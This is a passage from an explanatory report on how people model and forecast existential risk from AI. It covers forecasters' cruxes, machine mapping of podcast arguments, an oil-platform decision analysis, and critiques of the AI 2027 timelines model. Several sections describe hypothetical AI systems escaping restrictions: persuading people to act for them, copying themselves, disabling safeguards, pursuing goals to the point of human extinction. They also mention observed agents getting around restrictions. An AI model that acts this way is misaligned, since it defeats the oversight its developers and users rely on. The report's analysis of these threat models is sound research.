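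Even that small gain depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely a yes is on the METR question. Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9 percent when weighted by the 31.5 percent chance she gives a yes. If Blake had also given a yes a 31.5 percent chance and kept his other answers, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. In general, on these measures, two consistent forecasters who agree on how likely each answer is cannot expect the answer to bring them closer on average. A shared crux therefore has to be a question on which their forecasts already differ.

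The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent after a yes, but thought a yes had only a 1 percent chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance. Some of the concerned group said a yes would worry them less, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

The question runs until 31 December 2030. For a yes, an evaluator has to find all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation, so evidence that a model can acquire resources but not evade shutdown would not be enough. If several evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. One sceptic pointed out that models might have the three abilities "only barely", and that a yes would probably make people strengthen their safeguards.

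Other questions would widen the disagreement. The most divisive was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 percent. The median sceptic would not change theirs, because they saw no reason to follow people whose reasoning had not convinced them so far. Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

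Several popular topics had no value for the median person on either side. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release. The wording may explain some of these results.

### What did divide the groups

Since no question about the next few years explained much of the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for its sources in what participants wrote and said. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow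 progress in robotics and slow adoption. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up its own development and thought it could act through people and computers without robots.

The two groups also disagreed about what AI systems would want. The median probability that a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent among the concerned and 0.02 percent among the sceptics. Sceptics thought AI systems could have a huge range of goals, few of which would require getting rid of humanity. The concerned group thought the goal hardly mattered, because a system pursuing almost anything might treat people as a threat or use up the resources they live on.

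Many sceptics stressed how hard it is to kill everyone, including people in remote places. This explains only part of the difference. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median probability was still 1 percent among sceptics and 32 percent on the other side.

The two groups also disagreed about how society would respond. The sceptics expected early harm to provoke restrictions, and gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely. The concerned group gave that outcome 4 percent, citing the commercial and strategic pressure on developers to keep going.

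These disagreements rested on a dispute about evidence. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted to see real systems behave dangerously. They also thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, while the concerned participants, like Soares, thought survival would require many things to go right. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, while sceptics started from humanity's long survival and the usual slowness of change. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

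Participants sometimes disagreed about what a piece of evidence would mean. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. If such growth happened, ten participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would keep it the same. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Growiec and Prettner's model assumes one side of this dispute, since explosive growth in the model requires an AI takeover.

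### The gap over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a longer period and two bad outcomes besides extinction: the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical wellbeing below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives the median probability that AI causes at least one of the three outcomes in each period. The columns need not add up to 100 percent, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.

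| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group is at about 40 percent and the sceptics at about 30. On the original question, the concerned median is more than 160 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. The longer list alone, with the period still ending in 2100, cuts the ratio to less than 5 but widens the gap to 27 points. The longer period then narrows the gap to 10 points.

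Many of the sceptics therefore doubt mainly that AI will cause extinction in this century. This matters for policy because someone who expects serious harm from AI in 2300 has less reason to support a pause now than someone who expects it in 2045. It also fits a comment from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who shared most of the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction confusing.

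### How far to trust the predicted changes of mind

All these scores depend on people's predictions of how they would react to news, and there are signs that such predictions are unreliable. The concerned participants mostly did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention. The concerned participants also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters of increasing size happened before 2030. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they had ten minutes to answer and 17 percent when they had about an hour.

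The answers also cannot show what a policy would achieve. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated each event as a sign of what the world would be like by then. Congress might pass strict AI laws, for example, because something frightening has happened. A forecaster who learns of such a law could therefore raise their estimate of the risk, even if they think the law itself reduces it. In a decision model, p and rp must instead describe what the developer's choice would cause.

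### Finding better questions

The cruxes might have been weak because the questions were poorly chosen. In a companion project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions by building conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks made of forecasting questions. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would shift that probability a lot. In some cases, they were asked to assume that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each result would change their minds.

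Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best question from the websites.

The interview questions had an advantage in this comparison, because forecasting websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The comparison also relied on only eight raters. But it suggests that people following AI risk through popular forecasting questions are watching the wrong things. Superforecasters found questions about concrete harms from AI most informative, but these made up only 7 percent of the website questions, compared with 20 percent of those from the interviews. Experts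 cared more about advanced capabilities and whether alignment had succeeded. The method took a great deal of labour, and the institute suggests writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI produced an early "warning shot" than if it did not. One reader objected that a warning might frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. Both can be true, because a warning shot may be evidence of a more dangerous world and still make that world safer than it would have been without one.

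### Which group has forecast better so far?

If one group had a better record on AI, people could give its long-range forecasts more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked forecasts from the 169 participants in its 2022 tournament against 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

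This gives no reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's. The two groups had largely agreed about the near future, so later events could do little to show which group forecasts better. The underestimates are some evidence against the belief that AI will change the world slowly, which the sceptics rely on more heavily. They have little bearing on what goals AI systems will have or how well society will respond.

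### Taking arguments apart by machine

The adversarial collaboration needed 22 willing people and hundreds of hours from them. Koçak and colleagues wanted a method that works on what people have already said in public. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, in which scientists, entrepreneurs and others talk at length, often about AI.

At each step, two language models did the same task separately and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, including unstated premises that the argument needed to make sense. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Finally, on a given topic, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. If the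 two were inconsistent, the models identified the premises that clashed and which clashes would disappear if another were settled. The clashes that would remain are the roots of the disagreement.

Each premise belongs to one of five types. The table shows how often speakers left each type unstated across all topics, and what the two sides clashed over on existential risk. Each figure marked "about" is what remains after subtracting the figures for the other four types.

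| Type of premise | What it claims | Left unstated | Share of premises on existential risk | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 9% | 39% | 19% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | 32% | 29% | 40% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 43% | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | A term means something | 40% | about 5% | about 4% |

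Causal claims and forecasts made up about 40 percent of the premises but two-thirds of the root disagreements. Factual claims and value judgments were underrepresented among those disagreements.

In one comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually, so developers can add safeguards as they go, and that good AI systems can be used against rogue ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable. The models identified seven disagreements between them and traced these to three questions: whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance.

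For 76 percent of the conclusions, the argument depended on at least one unstated premise. People may leave out their values because they take them for granted, and a listener who doesn't share them could then mistake a dispute about values for one about facts. The models tried to fill in the missing premises, which reduces the risk of overlooking an unstated conflict. The method did pick up values in another debate, about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who created a companion app, argued that AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but thought human contact was preferable in itself. A third of all the clashes on that topic were over evaluative premises, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

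### How good is the machine's reading?

Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. In an earlier round, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. These are good results, but the students compared the chains with summaries that language models had written, so the check would miss anything lost or distorted in the summaries.

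The main finding depends on a later step, in which the models identify and classify the conflicts. For this step, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, the first two models both found the same conflict as the final answer in 74 percent of cases, and placed it in exactly the same premises in 60 percent. When they matched on a conflict, they agreed on its type 85 percent of the time. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so these figures measure consistency better than accuracy.

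Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, dismisses arguments for existential risk because nobody can test them. His objection is close to what the sceptical forecasters said about multi-step arguments, and it fits none of the types well. The study classes LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement over the history of countermeasures as factual, but both could accept the same history and still differ on whether it is a guide to superintelligence.

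Finally, one podcast's guests are not a representative sample of people with views on AI risk. They also did not argue with each other. If they had, one of them might have conceded a point or explained what they meant.

### Do explicit premises bring agreement?

Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their conclusion that the two sides disagree more about causes and forecasts than about morals. That support is weaker than it looks, because the forecasters estimated a probability, and people with opposite values can give the same probability. The podcast study likewise sorted speakers by how dangerous they think AI is. Neither design left much room for the value premises that changed the answer so much in Jones's and Bostrom's models, such as how much extra wealth is worth or whether future generations count. The studies are good evidence that values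 do not explain most of the dispute about how large the risk is, but they don't show how much values explain the dispute about what to do.

The collaboration is the more direct test of whether spelling out the premises helps, and the result was discouraging. Participants identified where they differed, could state the other side's case, and finished almost as far apart as they began. Koçak and colleagues hope that a map of the argument will help the public and policymakers, though they do not expect it to reconcile the speakers. Their hope is plausible, but they did not test the map on any readers.

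The board in Phillips's story agreed on a product while still disputing the inputs, and people who disagree about AI risk may be able to do something similar. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity and a 25 percent chance called for the same policy response. Ann's equation shows when people with such different estimates would act alike. If a delay halves the risk of catastrophe, someone who puts that risk at 1 percent should accept losing up to 0.5 percent of a good future to get the delay, and someone who puts it at 25 percent should accept losing up to 14 percent. They can agree on any delay that loses less than 0.5 percent, so their dispute about the probability matters only for delays that lose more.

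## Why AI risk is harder to model than other contested decisions

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a public counterpart to Phillips's boardroom, the dispute over how to get rid of California's offshore oil platforms. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. After analysts built a decision model, 20 of the 22 organisations involved backed the same plan, and California made it law.

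### The oil platforms

*A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy, 2015) is the analysts' own account. It describes a "near consensus" but gives no count. Southern California had 27 platforms, and the leases required the owners to remove them completely once production ended. Complete removal could cost more than $1 billion and would destroy a rich habitat, because shellfish cover the steel supports and fish breed around them. The Ocean Science Trust, a non-profit that gives scientific advice on ocean policy, hired a team of biologists, economists, legal experts, decision analysts and a platform engineer to compare the alternatives.

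The team considered wind turbines, fish farms, gas terminals and hotels, but dropped them all as impractical. Two main options remained. The owners could remove a platform completely, or cut it off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef, a plan known as "rigs to reefs".

Next, the analysts drew up eight objectives and confirmed them with a committee of 15 managers, scientists and researchers. The list included cost, air quality, fish production, harm to marine mammals and strict compliance with the leases. Each option has a score u on each objective, and each user of the model chooses the weights w. The total value of an option is

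U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₈u₈.

Users compared specific ranges, because asking whether money matters more than sea lions in general is too vague to produce a weight. Someone might decide that going from the worst outcome for marine mammals (disturbance and possible deaths) to the best (no impact) is worth a fifth as much as cutting the cost from $250 million to zero. Cost then gets a weight of 100 and marine mammals get 20, which values that improvement at $50 million.

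Partial removal ranked first for Harmony, the largest platform, under the analysts' base weights. They then varied each weight from 0 to 100, one at a time, and only the weight on strict compliance could reverse the result. Uncertainty about the cost of removal affected the result less than disagreement about most of the weights.

Henrion's *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (2015) reports that an oil company and an anglers' group ran the model themselves, while others discussed the results in workshops. Most of them came to favour partial removal once it was clear that this option could save more than $500 million and preserve much of the marine life. A proposal to put at least 55 percent of the savings into an ocean conservation fund won further support. Groups with opposing interests had also backed the study itself. Analytica's *Controversy to consensus*, a case study by the makers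 of the software, lists Chevron, Ocean Conservancy and two anglers' groups among the supporters.

Only local environmental organisations actively opposed the plan, arguing that oil companies would drill more elsewhere if they did not have to clean up after themselves. The legislature passed it almost unanimously in 2010 as AB 2503, after changes that the Ocean Science Trust said reflected some of the study's main findings.

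California's reefing law had produced no reefs by 2025. Smith and Byrd (2025), who are industry consultants, write in *Idle Iron Decommissioning Offshore California and the Need to Amend Reefing Legislation* that operators find the law unworkable. They object to its liability rules, the share of the savings they must give up, and the requirement that the first applicant pay to set up the state's reef programme. Legislators had tried to reward early action by letting operators keep 45 percent of the savings until 2017 and 35 percent after that. According to Smith and Byrd, 85 percent would now go to marine conservation.

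The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2023), which regulates the 23 platforms in federal waters, then chose complete removal so that nothing on the seabed could interfere with shipping or fishing. The stakeholders had treated ocean access as a minor objective. Reefs are still possible because BSEE named partial removal the environmentally preferred alternative in the same decision, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *California Artificial Reef Plan Development Gets Underway* (2024). BSEE's *Background and Current Stats* (2026) lists eight platforms at various stages of decommissioning.

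The model helped people agree, but it did not include how the owners would respond to the final terms, and it did not bind the agency that made the final decision. It was still a success, but it depended on conditions that mostly do not hold for AI.

### Conditions that fail for AI

The options for AI are harder to define than the two oil-platform options, which everyone understood. Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run showed that even a "delay" is hard to define.

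The oil-platform options also involved less conflict, because partial removal was both cheaper and better for most of the environmental objectives, which Henrion calls unusual for an environmental decision. Delaying AI increases safety but postpones benefits, so people who weigh the two differently have a real conflict.

In California, the parties accepted one list of objectives and differed mainly over the weights. For AI, people also disagree about whose interests belong on the list, such as those of future generations. Some objections do not fit a list of weighted objectives. A user who gives strict compliance a weight of 100 values it at $250 million on a single platform, but some environmental groups considered it paramount, which no finite weight can express. Häggström's demand for democratic consent is similar. A modeller can accept a few such dissenters if everybody else agrees, as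 they nearly did in California.

The oil-platform team also had records from 40 earlier decommissioning projects, in which actual costs averaged about 12 percent more than the estimates. Henrion and colleagues raised their own estimates by that much and used the same projects to estimate their uncertainty. As a result, their 90th-percentile estimate of a platform's cost was only about 1.7 times their 10th-percentile estimate.

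People disagree about which past cases are similar to superhuman AI, which has no track record of its own. New government programmes and new kinds of business also lack precedents, but people can rely on similar cases to judge them. In *Where's the foom?*, a 2023 forum discussion of Cowen's demand for a model, one commenter thinks Cowen reasons from past technologies, most of which turned out well, while the commenter reasons from new human species, whose arrival never went well for the older ones.

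Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. If k of n past cases ended badly, the rule estimates the chance that the next one will end badly as (k + 1) / (n + 2). Someone who counts 98 powerful technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe, gets 1/100, or 1 percent. Someone who counts five older human species, all of which died out, gets 6/7, or 86 percent. Someone who thinks AI has no precedents sets both k and n to zero and gets 50 percent. All three use the same formula, and more data about technologies or extinct species would not show which list AI belongs on.

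Many of the arguments about AI risk concern systems that do not exist yet. A biologist can count the fish around a platform, but claims about how a superintelligence would behave must rest partly on abstract reasoning, which many sceptics distrust in general. Their doubt is not about any particular premise, so the Analytica model could include it only as a weight on the whole argument.

AI risk is also hard to model because researchers use concepts that do not match, such as transformative AI, AGI and Carlsmith's APS systems. By some counts, there are as many as five partly overlapping views of how AI could cause a catastrophe. A modeller cannot treat these arguments as independent, because they share assumptions. If three independent routes to catastrophe each had a 10 percent chance, the total risk would be about 27 percent. If all three depended on the same premise, which had a 10 percent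 chance of being true, and were certain once it held, the total would be 10 percent.

Experts' answers to the same question about AI risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, as those of Carlsmith's reviewers did. The top of the oil-platform team's cost range was only 1.7 times the bottom, and the team could show that this uncertainty hardly mattered. But the experts' estimates of AI risk range from far below to far above 3.9 percent, Ann's threshold for preferring a delay, so her choice depends on which estimate she accepts.

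A forecast of AI risk may also change the risk itself. Suppose that the risk would be 20 percent if nobody worried about it, and that each percentage point in an official forecast prompts precautions that remove 2 percent of that risk. A forecast of 20 percent would then cut the actual risk to 12 percent, and only a forecast of about 14.3 percent would be correct. A forecast could also raise the risk if it convinced governments that AI is a decisive weapon and started a race.

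Finally, an AI system may look for ways around the model's assumptions, which an oil platform cannot do. A capable system with an unintended goal might search for options that its developers had overlooked.

### What a model would need in order to test the argument

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether any formal model could avoid these problems. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Someone who thinks real AI is safe could accept the hypothesis, because it concerns only extreme optimisation, which may never be achievable.

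Kovarik and colleagues' method does not require a realistic model. Suppose Alice aims a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A crude model could test Bob's argument, but only if the Moon can move in it. Similarly, Kovarik and colleagues go through an argument for the hypothesis and ask what a model would have to contain for each step to be true or false in it.

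The example for the last step is a robot inside a chalk circle that its owners have told it not to leave. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had foreseen.

The table gives the five conditions. The first applies to any model, and the other four come from the steps of the argument.

| Step in the argument | What the model must contain | An example that fails |
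|---|---|---|
| (Any argument) | A serious attempt to represent the real phenomenon | Chess as a model of a medieval war |
| People cannot specify what they value perfectly | "Human", "happy" and "harm" are not basic building blocks | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | Almost everything can be changed or dismantled | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
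| Taken far enough, this kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without people |
| A powerful agent can get around restrictions | At least one way around: using other agents, copying itself, disabling the restrictions, or exploiting something its designer did not know | A model of Earth built in the game Minecraft |

For a rigorous proof, the model must also be solvable, meaning that experts can find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world, even though the real world meets the other conditions perfectly.

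The conditions make the model harder to solve because each one makes it more complicated. If people are not basic building blocks, the analyst has to specify which arrangements of smaller parts count as a living person. If everything can be dismantled, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of objects. A world of only 100 objects, each either intact or dismantled, has about 10³⁰ states.

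The alternative to modelling is to experiment, but nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly, and even indirect evidence often requires building more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real. They don't prove that a model meeting all five conditions must be unsolvable, or that meeting the conditions would be enough to make a model informative.

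### Trying the conditions on a small model

In a toy model, the world has 100 units of land, and people need at least 10 to survive. An AI system aims to produce as much as possible, and its goal does not include human welfare. x units of land produce √x units of output.

More land always means more output, so the system seizes as much as it can. If it can seize at most 80 of the 100 units, people survive on the other 20. If it can seize all 100, everyone dies. The model is easy to solve, and it matches the hypothesis that extinction happens only when the system is powerful enough.

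In this world, the designers can make the system safe with a one-line rule that it must leave 10 units alone. It then takes 90, everyone survives, and output falls by about 5 percent, from 10 to about 9.5.

Neither result is much evidence about real AI. The model represents people as a number, so its designers can protect them with a simple rule, but the argument's first step is that nobody can write such a rule for the real world. The modeled system also cannot get around the rule, whereas the argument's last step is that a powerful system would. An analyst could add a probability b that the system gets around the rule, but the risk of extinction would then equal b, the number already in dispute.

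Hudson's market model has the same weakness, since killing everyone is one of the actions available to the AI system. The test therefore supports Kovarik and colleagues' claim that these models are easy to solve because they assume away the disputed steps.

Their conditions apply to models that test whether the danger exists. Bostrom's and Gan's models fail most of these conditions, and neither includes an AI system that chooses its own actions, but both take the risk as an input and are meant for deciding how to respond to it. A decision-maker like Ann also needs to know only whether the risk is above her threshold, which does not require a proof of extinction.

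Kovarik and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into independent parts and studying each with a simpler model. One model could cover how well people can specify goals, and another whether an agent can escape a particular kind of restriction. But these parts overlap, because people also have to specify restrictions without loopholes. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions are closely tied.

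### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Developers of nuclear weapons, like developers of AI, have feared that their technology might kill everyone. In the 1940s, before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or oceans in an unstoppable chain reaction. They had no earlier case to learn from and could not safely test the possibility.

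The physicists who considered whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere knew what to calculate. The fire could spread only if nuclear reactions in the air released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Physicists agreed on the theory and could study the reactions on a small scale. As one participant in *Where's the foom?* points out, there is no general science of intelligence with which to do the equivalent calculation for AI.

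Calculations based on an accepted theory can still be wrong. Another participant recalls that the designers of the hydrogen bomb wrongly expected lithium-7 (the comment says lithium-6) to add nothing to the explosion. As a result, the Castle Bravo test of 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. The designers had left a reaction out of their calculation, an error similar to the missing connection in the 1956 model of contract bidding.

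Another participant in the discussion thought AI researchers were asking too much of a model. The Los Alamos physicists worked on the one step that mattered most without waiting for a theory of the bomb's effects on society or the human body, and AI researchers could try to do the same. This is good advice, and close to what Kovarik and colleagues suggest. But it worked at Los Alamos because the answer did not depend on politics or how people behaved. An earlier comment suggested that most AI risk might come from theft, government pressure and careless organisations, and those risks would remain even if someone modelled the technical step perfectly.

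The table compares the atmospheric calculation with two other problems.

| | Igniting the atmosphere | A new pathogen | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of similar cases | None | Past outbreaks | None that people agree on |
| Accepted theory of the mechanism | Yes | In large part | No |
| What researchers can test safely | The reactions, on a small scale | The pathogen, in a secure laboratory | Weaker systems |
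| Do people's reactions affect the outcome? | Not once the bomb explodes | Yes | Yes |
| Could the thing itself plan around safeguards? | No | No, though it can evolve | Possibly |

Several of the difficulties in modelling AI risk also arise with other risks. Epidemiologists have to allow for people who stay at home because of a forecast. Climate modellers have to guess at future policies, and economists who use their results disagree about how much weight to give future generations. But those modellers can check at least part of their work against measurements.

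Anyone modelling nuclear war, like anyone modelling AI risk, has to consider an opponent that plans, in this case a government that looks for weaknesses in the other side's defences. But the modeller knows roughly what governments want and what human planners can do. Only AI risk combines an opponent with unknown goals, which may be more capable than the people modelling it, with the lack of an accepted theory of how its abilities and goals develop.

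### What AI agents can show

Some aspects of AI risk are becoming easier to study, because companies now deploy AI agents that write code, browse the web and use other software over long tasks. Researchers can watch what these agents do when a restriction keeps them from reaching their goal. How much an observation should change someone's mind depends on what they expected to see.

Suppose Eve gives a 20 percent chance to the pessimistic view that powerful AI systems will get around every restriction. She then learns that an agent has got around one. If the pessimistic view is right, she would have put the chance of this at 90 percent. If her alternative is that AI systems simply do as they are told, she would have put it at only 5 percent, and the news should raise her confidence in the pessimistic view from 20 to 82 percent. But if her alternative is that agents misbehave at first and developers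 then correct them, she might have put it at 60 percent, and the same news should raise her confidence only to 27 percent.

Observed cases of AI systems getting around restrictions count heavily against the belief that these systems only follow instructions. They are much less useful for predicting whether developers will correct the problem before systems become far more powerful. These cases also involve agents that people were able to observe and stop, while the dispute is about systems that people might not be able to stop.

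The steps from such behaviour to a catastrophe also need more work. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that writers mostly describe the risk of extinction in vague, a priori terms and rarely explain how today's systems could threaten humanity. Chin instead draws a separate path for each type of risk, from a hazard through an event to the harm. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model that can help make them, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the harm is mass injury and death. Companies already test their models for some of these hazards, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

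Chin distinguishes linear risks of this kind from non-linear ones, in which small failures combine in unforeseen ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents", because they can happen in tightly connected systems even when every component seems to work as intended. A chain of premises suits a linear risk. If the risk is non-linear, researchers could test every agent separately, find nothing wrong, and still miss the danger that comes from how the agents affect one another.

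## What has gone wrong when such models were used

A chain of premises will misjudge a risk that does not behave like a chain, however good the probabilities are. Froolow, the health economist who had claimed that uncertainty lowers the risk, thinks that people who model AI risk often overlook errors of this kind. For an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023, Froolow searched three forums on AI safety and effective altruism for formal models. Froolow found many ways of estimating parameters, including expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with biological brains, but only one published model structure, Carlsmith's chain. Soares's alternative had no numbers, and the MTAIR model was unfinished. The search left out economic models such as Aschenbrenner's, so the count applies only to the forums.

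### A race instead of a chain

To show that structure matters, Froolow changed a single assumption. Carlsmith's model calculates the probability that six things all happen, while Froolow's simulates which of three outcomes comes first: an AI system beyond human control causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment so completely that this risk disappears, or something else, such as a pandemic or a permanent dictatorship, ruins humanity's future. Each step has a duration as well as a probability. The program draws the durations from Froolow's survey and repeats the simulation thousands of times. It fixes each step's probability at the survey average, so that only the timing can change the result.

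The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060, which would be slightly too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and a model that uses only the medians leaves out their forecasts.

Replacing a range of possible values with its median can change a model's estimate of risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in 30 years unless researchers solve alignment before then, and that solving it is equally likely to take 20, 35 or 50 years. If the model uses only the median of 35 years, the solution comes too late and the risk stays at 10 percent. If it uses all three possibilities, the solution comes in time in a third of cases and the risk is 6.7 percent.

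The real drop may be smaller than Froolow's figures suggest. Some of the missing risk moved to the other disasters, so total risk fell by less than AI risk did. Respondents may also have allowed for future alignment research when they estimated the probability that AI systems would be misaligned, in which case including the race counts that research twice. Froolow admits that treating alignment as one event is probably wrong, and that the model could be "simple, compelling and wrong".

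Froolow, an outsider, cut the risk estimate by a third by borrowing one idea from other researchers. He suspects that a better account of how people might solve alignment in stages could halve the reduced estimate. Froolow's changes lower the risk and Soares's would raise it, so a modeller can influence the result by choosing which assumption to challenge, without changing any of the probabilities.

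### A growth curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks. The project also published a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, based on a close reading of its code.

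The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's measured trend in AI time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80 percent, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of work, while a second forecaster put it at about six weeks.

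The forecasters gave 45 percent of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon is then infinite, regardless of its starting value. The table applies this formula to Lifland's ten-year threshold, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work and leaving out any help that AI gives to AI research.

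| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Ten-year horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Ten-year horizon, starting from 15 nanoseconds | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary exponential) | 73 months | 234 months | never |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months | 90 months |
| 10% (AI 2027) | 37 months | 45 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months | 30 months |

In the AI 2027 setting, each doubling of an AI system's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter would therefore delay reaching ten years of work by only eight months. With ordinary exponential growth, the same change adds more than 13 years. The 10 percent matters much more than the starting point, but the forecasters had entered it with no uncertainty.

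The complete model was less extreme because it mixed this curve with slower ones. When a Reddit user set its starting value to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a much weaker system should also start with much slower doublings. By this reasoning, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This resolves the paradox, but it makes the usual one-way sensitivity analysis meaningless, because the starting horizon and the initial doubling time have to change together.

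titotal also asked what could cause such growth. On this curve, AI goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too short for new chips, data or staff to make much difference. The AI Futures Project replies that the horizon compares AI with people. A system that plans and corrects its mistakes better than people do could finish anything they could, however long they needed, so its horizon would be infinite. That sounds absurd to someone who thinks of the horizon as a measure of how many steps a task has. The project says it has often seen people talk past each other in this way, so part of the dispute is over a definition.

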